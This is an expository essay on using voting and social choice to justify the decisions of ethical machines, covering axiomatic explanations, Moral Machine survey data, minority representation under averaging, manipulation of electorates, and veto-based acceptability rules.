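- *Adequacy*: every axiom in the basis belongs to a collection that the audience accepts.
- *Nontriviality*: at least one voting rule satisfies the whole basis. Without this condition, contradictory axioms could justify anything.

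One of their examples has three voters. Two hold *a > b > c* and the third holds *c > b > a*. The argument for *a* has three steps:

1. Take one of the *a > b > c* voters alone. By faithfulness, her favourite, *a*, wins.
2. Take the other two voters, whose rankings are exact opposites. Every pair of options ties, so by cancellation all three options win.
3. Combine the two groups. Option *a* is the only winner they share, so by reinforcement *a* alone wins.

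Anyone who accepts the three axioms must accept *a*, whichever voting rule they prefer. Boixel and Endriss add that choosing *b* would not be unreasonable. As with moral theories, a cautious person could reject the cancellation step and prefer *b*.

### How long the argument must be

An argument with a thousand steps would convince few people. Peters and colleagues proved that, with a suitable set of axioms, the number of steps needed to explain a Borda result grows at most with the square of the number of options, however many voters there are. Their explanation of the result for Burlington's 2009 mayoral election, with more than 3,000 voters, is barely longer than one for eight voters and four options.

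The Borda winner depends only on the margins of the pairwise comparisons, so the method rebuilds those margins from small groups of voters with an obvious result, such as a symmetrical cycle, and joins the groups by reinforcement. With *m* options there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 margins, so four options have six, twelve have 66 and three hundred have 44,850.

Peters and colleagues also proved that when there are many voters, an argument using these axioms cannot be much shorter for almost every profile. For plurality and for approval voting, in which voters mark every acceptable option, the length needed grows only in proportion to the number of options.

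The food charity chooses among hundreds of organisations, and Peters and colleagues call an explanation of quadratic length a "nonstarter" in that case. The charity could explain only the choice among the twelve highest-ranked recipients, but removing losing options can change the Borda winner, so the argument might support a different recipient. An argument that uses the options' total scores instead of all the margins might be shorter, but Peters and colleagues know of no suitable set of axioms for it.

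### Software that finds the arguments

Boixel and Endriss's program starts with the assumption that the desired outcome does not win and adds every application of the axioms. It then searches for a smallest set of these statements that contradict each other. The statements in that set, apart from the initial assumption, form the explanation. With three voters and three options, searching for all minimal justifications of one outcome took 5 to 30 minutes.

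Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022) made the search much faster in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*. Their program starts with applications that mention only the actual profile and considers related profiles only if it finds no argument. The table gives some of their results.

| Options | Voters | Profiles | Share explained | Average time | Longest time |
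|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | all 222 distinct types | 100% | 0.45 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 12 | 180 random | 100% | 0.9 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 4 | 4 | all 762 distinct types | 67% | 3 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 4 | 8 | 180 random | 93% | 2.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 180 from real rankings | 89% | 57 seconds | 8.2 minutes |

With four options, the researchers limited how far the program could move from the actual profile, partly because people find very indirect arguments hard to follow. Some of the unexplained profiles may therefore have a more complicated justification.

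These times would suit a committee choosing among a few policies. A car could not wait for such an argument before acting, but its manufacturer could produce one afterwards.

### Two arguments from the same ballots

Boixel and Endriss prove that a single set of axioms cannot justify two different outcomes for the same profile, because at least one voting rule must satisfy the set, and that rule would have to return both outcomes. But different sets of axioms can justify different outcomes.

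In the eleven-voter profile, the argument for *a* takes one step. Option *a* beats *b* and *c* by 6 to 5 each, so by Condorcet consistency it wins. But *b* also has a justification, from axioms that the Borda count satisfies:

1. Take six voters, two each with *a > b > c*, *b > c > a* and *c > a > b*. Their rankings treat the options symmetrically, so by anonymity and neutrality all three options win.
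2. Take the other two *a > b > c* voters and the two *b > a > c* voters. All four prefer *a* to *c*, so by Pareto efficiency *c* loses. Their rankings treat *a* and *b* symmetrically, so both win.
3. The remaining voter holds *b > c > a*, so by faithfulness *b* wins.
4. Option *b* is the only winner that all three groups share, so by reinforcement *b* alone wins.

A supporter of majority rule can accept the first three steps. Among the five voters outside the symmetrical group, *b* even beats *a* by 3 to 2. She has to reject only the last step, where the two arguments differ because of the familiar conflict between reinforcement and Condorcet consistency.

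Boixel and Endriss ran an experiment on all 216 profiles with three voters and three options. They could not have found such a conflict there, because some voting rules satisfy all seven of the axioms they used at that size. Of the 204 profiles with a Condorcet winner, the program could justify that winner without the Condorcet axiom in 168, and it never justified a different sole winner. In the other 12 profiles, the majorities form a cycle, and the program could justify only a three-way tie. A machine facing such a cycle could explain why it treats the options as tied, but not why it then picks one of them.

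Even for a Borda result, there is not always a convincing argument. If two voters hold *a > b > c* and one holds *b > c > a*, *a* and *b* tie with 4 points each. To derive this tie from the axioms that characterise the Borda count, the program would need much larger groups of imaginary voters, and Boixel and Endriss think such an argument would persuade few people. In the eight-voter example from Peters and colleagues, the argument involves copying every voter 16 times.

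### What a justification is worth when its rival has one too

A justification shows that an option is defensible, but not that it is the only defensible one. Requiring a justification still excludes some options. None of the voting rules compared earlier picks *c* from the eleven ballots, so *c* could be justified only by a set of axioms that none of those rules fully satisfies.

The greater danger is that a designer picks the axioms after seeing the result, since she could then defend either *a* or *b*. She can avoid this by announcing the axioms in advance. Peters and colleagues describe an explanation as showing users that the designer kept a promise about which axioms the outcome would satisfy.

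Boixel and Endriss suggest that a group unable to agree on a voting rule could rank the axioms beforehand. For each decision, the group would choose the outcome with the best justification, judging each justification by its least appealing axiom. This favours justifications that use few axioms. In the eleven-voter profile, *b* would win only if the group ranked Condorcet consistency below all five axioms in the justification for *b*. Yet Boixel and Endriss also say that a short justification isn't necessarily better, and that Condorcet consistency may be less a basic principle than a description of a family of voting rules.

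People may also disagree about which axioms to include. According to the NeurIPS review of *Explainable Voting* (2020), the reviewers discussed at length how appealing the axioms are and whether the results would help to explain AI systems. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) criticises work on axiomatic explanations for considering too narrow a set of axioms.

An explanation can be arbitrary even when everyone accepts the outcome. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) explains the choice of several options, such as a shortlist, by giving each voter an imaginary budget to spend on the selected options. Many sets of payments can fit the same result. The paper therefore requires voters who approve the same options to have equal budgets and make equal payments, so that the explanation doesn't suggest they differ in power when their votes are identical. It adds that this requirement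 alone does not remove all arbitrary differences.

### Does agreement between rules justify the choice?

Fioravanti and colleagues offer a way to avoid rival arguments. In the models they study, different kinds of dominance all lead to the same option, and they conclude that this agreement "justifies the choice of that alternative". Many voting rules select that option, so the designer can defend it by citing the properties of all those rules.

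This is a good argument if the agreement comes from people's own rankings. If majority comparisons and the Borda count had both picked *a* from the eleven ballots, supporters of either method would have had a reason to accept it. The designer would also have learned something about the voters from that agreement, because the two methods can disagree and in fact do.

In the models of Fioravanti and colleagues, the two methods must agree because a single parameter determines both the majority order and the order by position. Their agreement therefore follows from the choice of model, whatever the voters answered.

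The eleven-voter profile shows how this can mislead. If the designer fits a single Plackett-Luce process to the voters' pairwise preferences, the best fit implies that about 56% of people prefer *b* to *a*, although six of the eleven voters prefer *a*. All the common rules then pick *b* from the fitted model. The designer could cite Condorcet consistency as a reason for choosing *b*, even though *a* is the Condorcet winner among the real voters.

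A designer who wants to cite agreement between voting rules as a reason should therefore compare the rules on people's actual rankings or on separate models of each voter. If the rules agree there, the result doesn't depend on which of them she chose. She can then answer a complaint about the choice of rule, but not a complaint that the voters share a prejudice, because a shared prejudice would probably lead every rule to the same option.

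### Do people accept such explanations?

Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, tested explanations of ranked elections on more than 600 people. They collected some explanations from other people and generated others automatically from properties that theorists consider desirable. They gave 465 participants four different profiles in random order, with 29 voters and three candidates.

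The explanations affected participants' average satisfaction with the result and their willingness to accept it. In particular, they had a positive effect when the winner was the candidate a participant liked least. This suggests that explanations may also help when people lose from a machine's decision.

The survey *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) reports that axiom-based explanations also increased satisfaction in research on fair division by Nizri and colleagues. Those explanations used the axioms behind the Shapley value, a formula that divides a joint gain according to each participant's contribution. The survey also reports that explanations about participants' individual circumstances have worked. The pantry director might find it more helpful to hear that her pantry received a delivery yesterday than to read a derivation from axioms.

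Greater acceptance in these experiments does not show that the reasons are good, because people may also accept a persuasive but faulty explanation. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a valid argument and others an invalid one, and comparing how many accept each. The experiments also concerned elections and fair division, so they don't show how people would react to a machine's choice between a pantry and a kitchen, let alone its choice of who survives an accident.

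In 2022, researchers in Amsterdam released an online tool that derives justifications for small examples. Endriss (2022) announced it in *Automated justification of collective decisions* and invited users to rate the results. These ratings could help designers choose axioms that people find convincing.

### Explanations for a system that keeps changing

Autili and colleagues argue that a system should treat people's ethical preferences as requirements that it updates while running. They think that even an explicit ethical requirement can have several reasonable interpretations, so the system must choose among acceptable actions, make a justifiable decision and support explanations to the people it affects. Designers would specify how the system collects and revises preferences, detects conflicts and stays within legal limits, instead of fixing its ethical behaviour in advance. Autili and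 colleagues propose a research agenda and do not present a working system.

To give such explanations, a voting-based machine would need a record of the rankings, learned models and axioms used for each decision. If a drone flies closer to nesting birds in October than in June, an argument from June's rankings can't justify the October flight. The designer would have to search for a new argument whenever a change in the rankings breaks a step of the old one.

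She would also have to explain where the rankings came from. Peters and colleagues note that a system with learned models needs an explanation of each model as well as of how the software combines them. In the eleven-voter profile, a single wrongly predicted swap can make *b* the Condorcet winner. A one-step argument then justifies *b*, although the argument uses a ranking wrongly attributed to one voter.

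Unequal votes raise a similar problem. In an argument from axioms, each of the food charity's staff members, who has about 15 of the 100 votes, could count as 15 identical voters. The anonymity axiom would then guarantee that every vote counts equally, but not that every person does. If the pantry director asks why one employee counts 15 times, the charity would have to give the participants' reason, which was that staff know the whole operation.

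## Does majority support make the choice defensible?

In *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), visitors to the website strongly preferred to save children over older people and had a weaker preference for saving executives over homeless people. A car that followed these preferences would do what most voters wanted, but their votes don't show that an executive's life matters more than a homeless person's.

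Defenders of voting can accept this and still argue that no moral theory has enough support to settle the matter, that the machine must act anyway, and that giving everyone affected a say is fairer than letting its programmers decide. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) calls this the procedural justification and distinguishes it from two others.

One argument for following the majority is the wisdom of crowds, which holds that many people's combined views tend to be better than one person's. Baum replies that this requires some standard of what is better. The standard can't be the crowd's own view, because that would make the argument circular. A defender could say that a right answer exists but nobody can state it in advance, but then nobody could check how close the crowd comes to it.

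The other is abstention, in which designers who would rather not think about ethics leave the question to society. Baum thinks this fails outright because designers must make several ethical decisions before anyone can vote.

The procedural justification is the most promising of the three because it doesn't depend on the winning option being right. People who lose an election can still have reason to accept the result if the procedure treated them fairly. This reason is weakest when people vote on whose life counts for less. For example, a homeless man has little reason to accept a procedure in which other people vote on the value of his life.

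### Three decisions before the vote

In Baum's terms, the designer first decides standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). One of his examples is how fast a self-driving car should go. Driving faster saves the passengers time but uses more energy. If the car learns only from its passengers, the people who live with its pollution have no standing.

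How a machine measures people's views matters because people don't have a single, consistent set of them. Suppose an environmentalist drives fast but says that people should drive slowly. A car that learns from her driving will go fast, while one that learns from a questionnaire will go slowly. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies on how people weigh future gains against present ones. People seemed to value the future anywhere from more than the present to not at all, depending largely on the method.

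A designer could try to work out what people would want after careful reflection, but Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's views. He mentions the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that people should stop having children.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it most, so a vocal minority taught it to use vulgar language. Giving each person one vote might have prevented this, but it can also let a majority override a minority's interests.

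The designer can't leave the choice of who may vote to a vote, because someone must first decide who takes part in that vote. In the United States, women gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Future generations and animals can't answer a survey, so if they have standing, somebody must speak for them.

Baum concludes that voting at most reduces how far designers impose their own views. That reduction may still be worth having, because a designer who picks the electorate and the voting rule before seeing any answers has much less control over the machine's choices than one who programs each choice herself.

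### How the electorate changes the result

Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries by the strength of nine preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for saving women and a weaker one for saving people over pets.

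No preference reversed when the researchers divided respondents by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion. The choice of voters can still matter, because preferences often conflict in a dilemma, and differences in how strongly groups hold them can change the result.

In an invented example, two electorates give one point for each life saved. The first adds 0.5 points for saving a child, and the second adds 1.5. A car can save either one child or two elderly people. The first electorate favours the elderly people by 2 points to 1.5, and the second favours the child by 2.5 to 2.

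Neighbouring countries can differ too. France ranked second and Germany 74th in the strength of their preference for saving women, according to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*. If cars followed national votes, a car's priorities might change when it crossed from France into Germany.

A worldwide vote would avoid this but require a decision about how to weight countries. In the cluster analysis, countries had between 101 and 448,125 respondents. If each respondent had one vote, the country with the most respondents would have over 4,000 times as much influence as the country with the fewest. Giving each country one vote would make the countries equal, but a respondent in the country with the fewest would then have over 4,000 times as much influence as one in the country with the most.

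The website's respondents also chose to take part, so the majority view among them may differ from the majority view among the people the cars could hit. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the responses as the final word on what society wants.

### What averaging does to a minority

Averaging voters' weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues do, usually gives a minority less than its proportional say. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton derive this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* from a model with two groups, where everyone in a group has the same weights. Each voter's list of weights has the same overall size, so nobody gains influence by reporting larger numbers.

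One can picture each group's weights as an arrow whose direction shows the group's priorities. The average points somewhere between the two arrows. If the options differ evenly in all directions, the minority wins this share of the choices on which the groups disagree:

(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority).

For a minority of 30%, the formula gives:

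| Angle between the two groups | Disputed choices the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 25.8% |
| 150° | 12.5% |
| 170° | 4.3% |
| 180° | 0% |

The share falls because opposed weights cancel out. At 180°, the groups want opposite things on every feature, so the average of their weights points in exactly the majority's direction.

Whether this is unfair depends on what it is compared with. Honest averaging treats the minority better than a separate majority vote on each choice, in which the larger group would win every dispute. It falls short only of proportionality, under which a 30% minority would win 30% of disputes.

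The minority does worse if people misreport their weights. Suppose 70% of a food charity's panel care only about short drives and 30% care only about need. If everyone answers honestly, the average weights are 0.7 on short drives and 0.3 on need, and the minority wins about 26% of disputes. But the majority can report weights of 0.90 on short drives and −0.43 on need, as if it preferred to serve richer areas. The average weight on need is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0, so only distance affects the software's choices. The minority can't do better by changing its own answers.

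Feffer, Heidari and Lipton prove that whenever neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Such a stable pair of reports exists only if the angle between the groups is below about 155° when the minority is 30%, or below about 125° when it is 45%.

One informal argument is that a group's members don't need to coordinate, as long as each knows the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Moral Machine gave its visitors some of this information by showing them, after each session, how their priorities compared with the average of everyone else's. Visitors had little reason to lie, since no car would follow their answers, but stakeholders in a working system would have more to gain from lying.

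One remedy is to use the median weight for each feature. No individual can then gain by misreporting, but in the two-group model the median is always the majority's weight. The minority therefore loses every dispute even if everyone is honest.

Another option is to pick one person at random and use her weights, which gives nobody a reason to lie. If the machine picks a new person for each decision, a 30% minority wins about 30% of disputes. If the designer picks one person for all cars, the minority has a 30% chance of winning every dispute and a 70% chance of winning none. Either way, people may not want decisions to depend on a stranger's views.

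The three researchers also recommend that participants try to reconcile their values through discussion before anyone combines them. Discussion would suit a food charity's panel better than a website with more than a million voters.

### Manipulating who votes and what they want

A group can also change the result by changing who votes or what voters believe. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) sorts such methods by the decision they affect and by whether they take place during the system's design or its use. The table gives the paper's examples.

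| Decision | During design | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | give standing only to allies | kill rivals |
| Measurement | ask loaded questions | forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | draw voting districts to suit one side | – |

Outsiders might also hack the system or feed it misleading data. People are unlikely to kill to influence a food charity, but a pantry that wanted more deliveries could encourage its supporters to join the panel.

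Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that shifts society's combined values in the actor's favour, including teaching ethics, which he considers good. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and the vote can't provide one. If the system counts the views of all living adults, killing opponents breaks none of its rules, because the dead are no longer counted. Anyone who objects to the killing has to appeal to the law or to a moral theory.

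Past violence raises the same problem, because it has shaped which values are represented in a vote among people alive today. Baum argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, more people today would hold those peoples' values, which tend to give more weight to nature and future generations.

More subtly, a designer might compare several defensible designs and pick the one that produces the result she wants. As with axioms, she could reduce this risk by announcing the electorate, the questions and the voting rule in advance.

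As one solution, Baum considers combining voting with another ethical standard. For example, a machine could mainly maximise total wellbeing and follow votes only where doing so would reduce wellbeing slightly or not at all. This would limit the damage from a manipulated vote, but the designer would have to choose a moral theory, and the reason for voting was that people don't agree on one. People may find it easier to agree on a few specific prohibitions.

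### Limits on what people may vote on

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed ethical rules for automated cars in 2017. As Awad and colleagues describe them, one rule puts human life above animal life in a dilemma, and another prohibits distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. The commission left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

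If a car must hit either a person or a dog, the rule about animals forbids hitting the person, which leaves only one option and so nothing to vote on.

The rule about personal features instead removes information from the rankings. In the car system, the designer would have to replace the separate counts of different kinds of people with a single count of human victims. Two options that differ only in whether the car hits a child or an old man would then tie, and the car would need a neutral way to choose.

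The designer should leave age out of the survey questions, as the food charity's researchers did. Deleting the weight on age afterwards isn't enough, because if the children in the survey's dilemmas are more often pedestrians, people who want to save children will seem to favour pedestrians.

The German rule overrides one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data, where the chance of saving a young character was 49 percentage points higher than for an old one. Awad and colleagues warn that policymakers who refuse to give children special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car sacrifices a child. They don't conclude that policymakers must follow the public on this.

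When a rule removes options, the outcome can depend on whether the designer applies it before or after the vote. Suppose the law forbids *c* in the eleven-voter profile. The designer gets *b* if she holds the Borda vote first, and *a* if she removes *c* first. If the aim is to keep a prejudice from having any influence, she should remove *c* first, because otherwise people's views of *c* would affect the choice between the lawful options.

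### Asking people what they could accept

Fixed prohibitions work only against harms that somebody foresaw. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose letting voters rule out options. Each voter ranks the options and reports which ones she finds acceptable. The result is a set of options that society consents to, which can contain all of them or none. A separate procedure then chooses from this set.

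They favour a rule called the Approval-Weighted Veto Core. A group of voters can block an option if none of them finds it acceptable and

(voters in the group) / (voters who accept the option) > 1 − (share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to it).

The rule also excludes any option that nobody accepts. A group thus needs fewer members to block an option that its members all rank near the bottom, and more to block one that many others accept.

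Suppose each of the eleven voters rejects only the option she ranks last. Three voters reject *a* and eight accept it. Those three prefer both other options, which are two thirds of the total. They can block *a* because the ratio of voters who reject it to voters who accept it, 3/8, is more than 1/3. Only two voters reject *b*, and they can't block it because 2/9 is less than 1/3. Six voters reject *c*, and they can block it because 6/5 is more than 1/3. Only *b* remains, although *a* is the Condorcet winner.

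The next table compares the largest share of options that a group can exclude under three rules, regardless of what other voters report. A majority threshold approves every option that at least half the voters accept. The proportional veto, which Dong and colleagues adapt from Hervé Moulin's work, lets a group exclude a share of the options equal to its share of the voters.

| Group's share of voters | Majority threshold | Proportional veto | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
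|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 67% |

Unlike the proportional veto, the new rule also guarantees that each option in the set is acceptable to at least half the voters. Dong and colleagues suggest then comparing the remaining options by majority, taking into account which ones voters accept. If there is an option that every voter accepts, this step leaves only options that every voter accepts.

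The rules were tested on five datasets. In one, people had judged four AI-written answers to each of 319 ethical prompts. Two others concerned kidney patients and policies for self-driving cars, with 60 test cases each. For 50 of the 319 prompts and 37 of the kidney cases, but none of the car cases, the majority threshold approved options that a minority could have blocked under the proportional veto. For 52 prompts and all the kidney and car cases, the proportional veto approved options that fewer than half the voters accepted. The new rule approved neither kind of option, and it approved about as many options overall as the majority threshold did.

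The AI answers give more direct evidence than the kidney and car cases because people could mark an AI answer as unacceptable. In the other two datasets, the researchers inferred acceptance from each person's feature weights. In the kidney data, for instance, they assumed that a voter accepted any patient with a positive score.

Dong and colleagues also assume that voters are honest. Suppose one of the three people who reject *a* in the eleven-voter example actually finds it acceptable. If she says so, the other two can't block *a*, so it stays in the set alongside *b*. Since *b* is her favourite, she has a reason to call *a* unacceptable.

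A veto can also protect a minority's prejudices as easily as its basic interests, so fixed prohibitions would still be needed. Voters might also veto every option. A review board can then decline to approve any treatment, but a car whose brakes have failed will still hit something.
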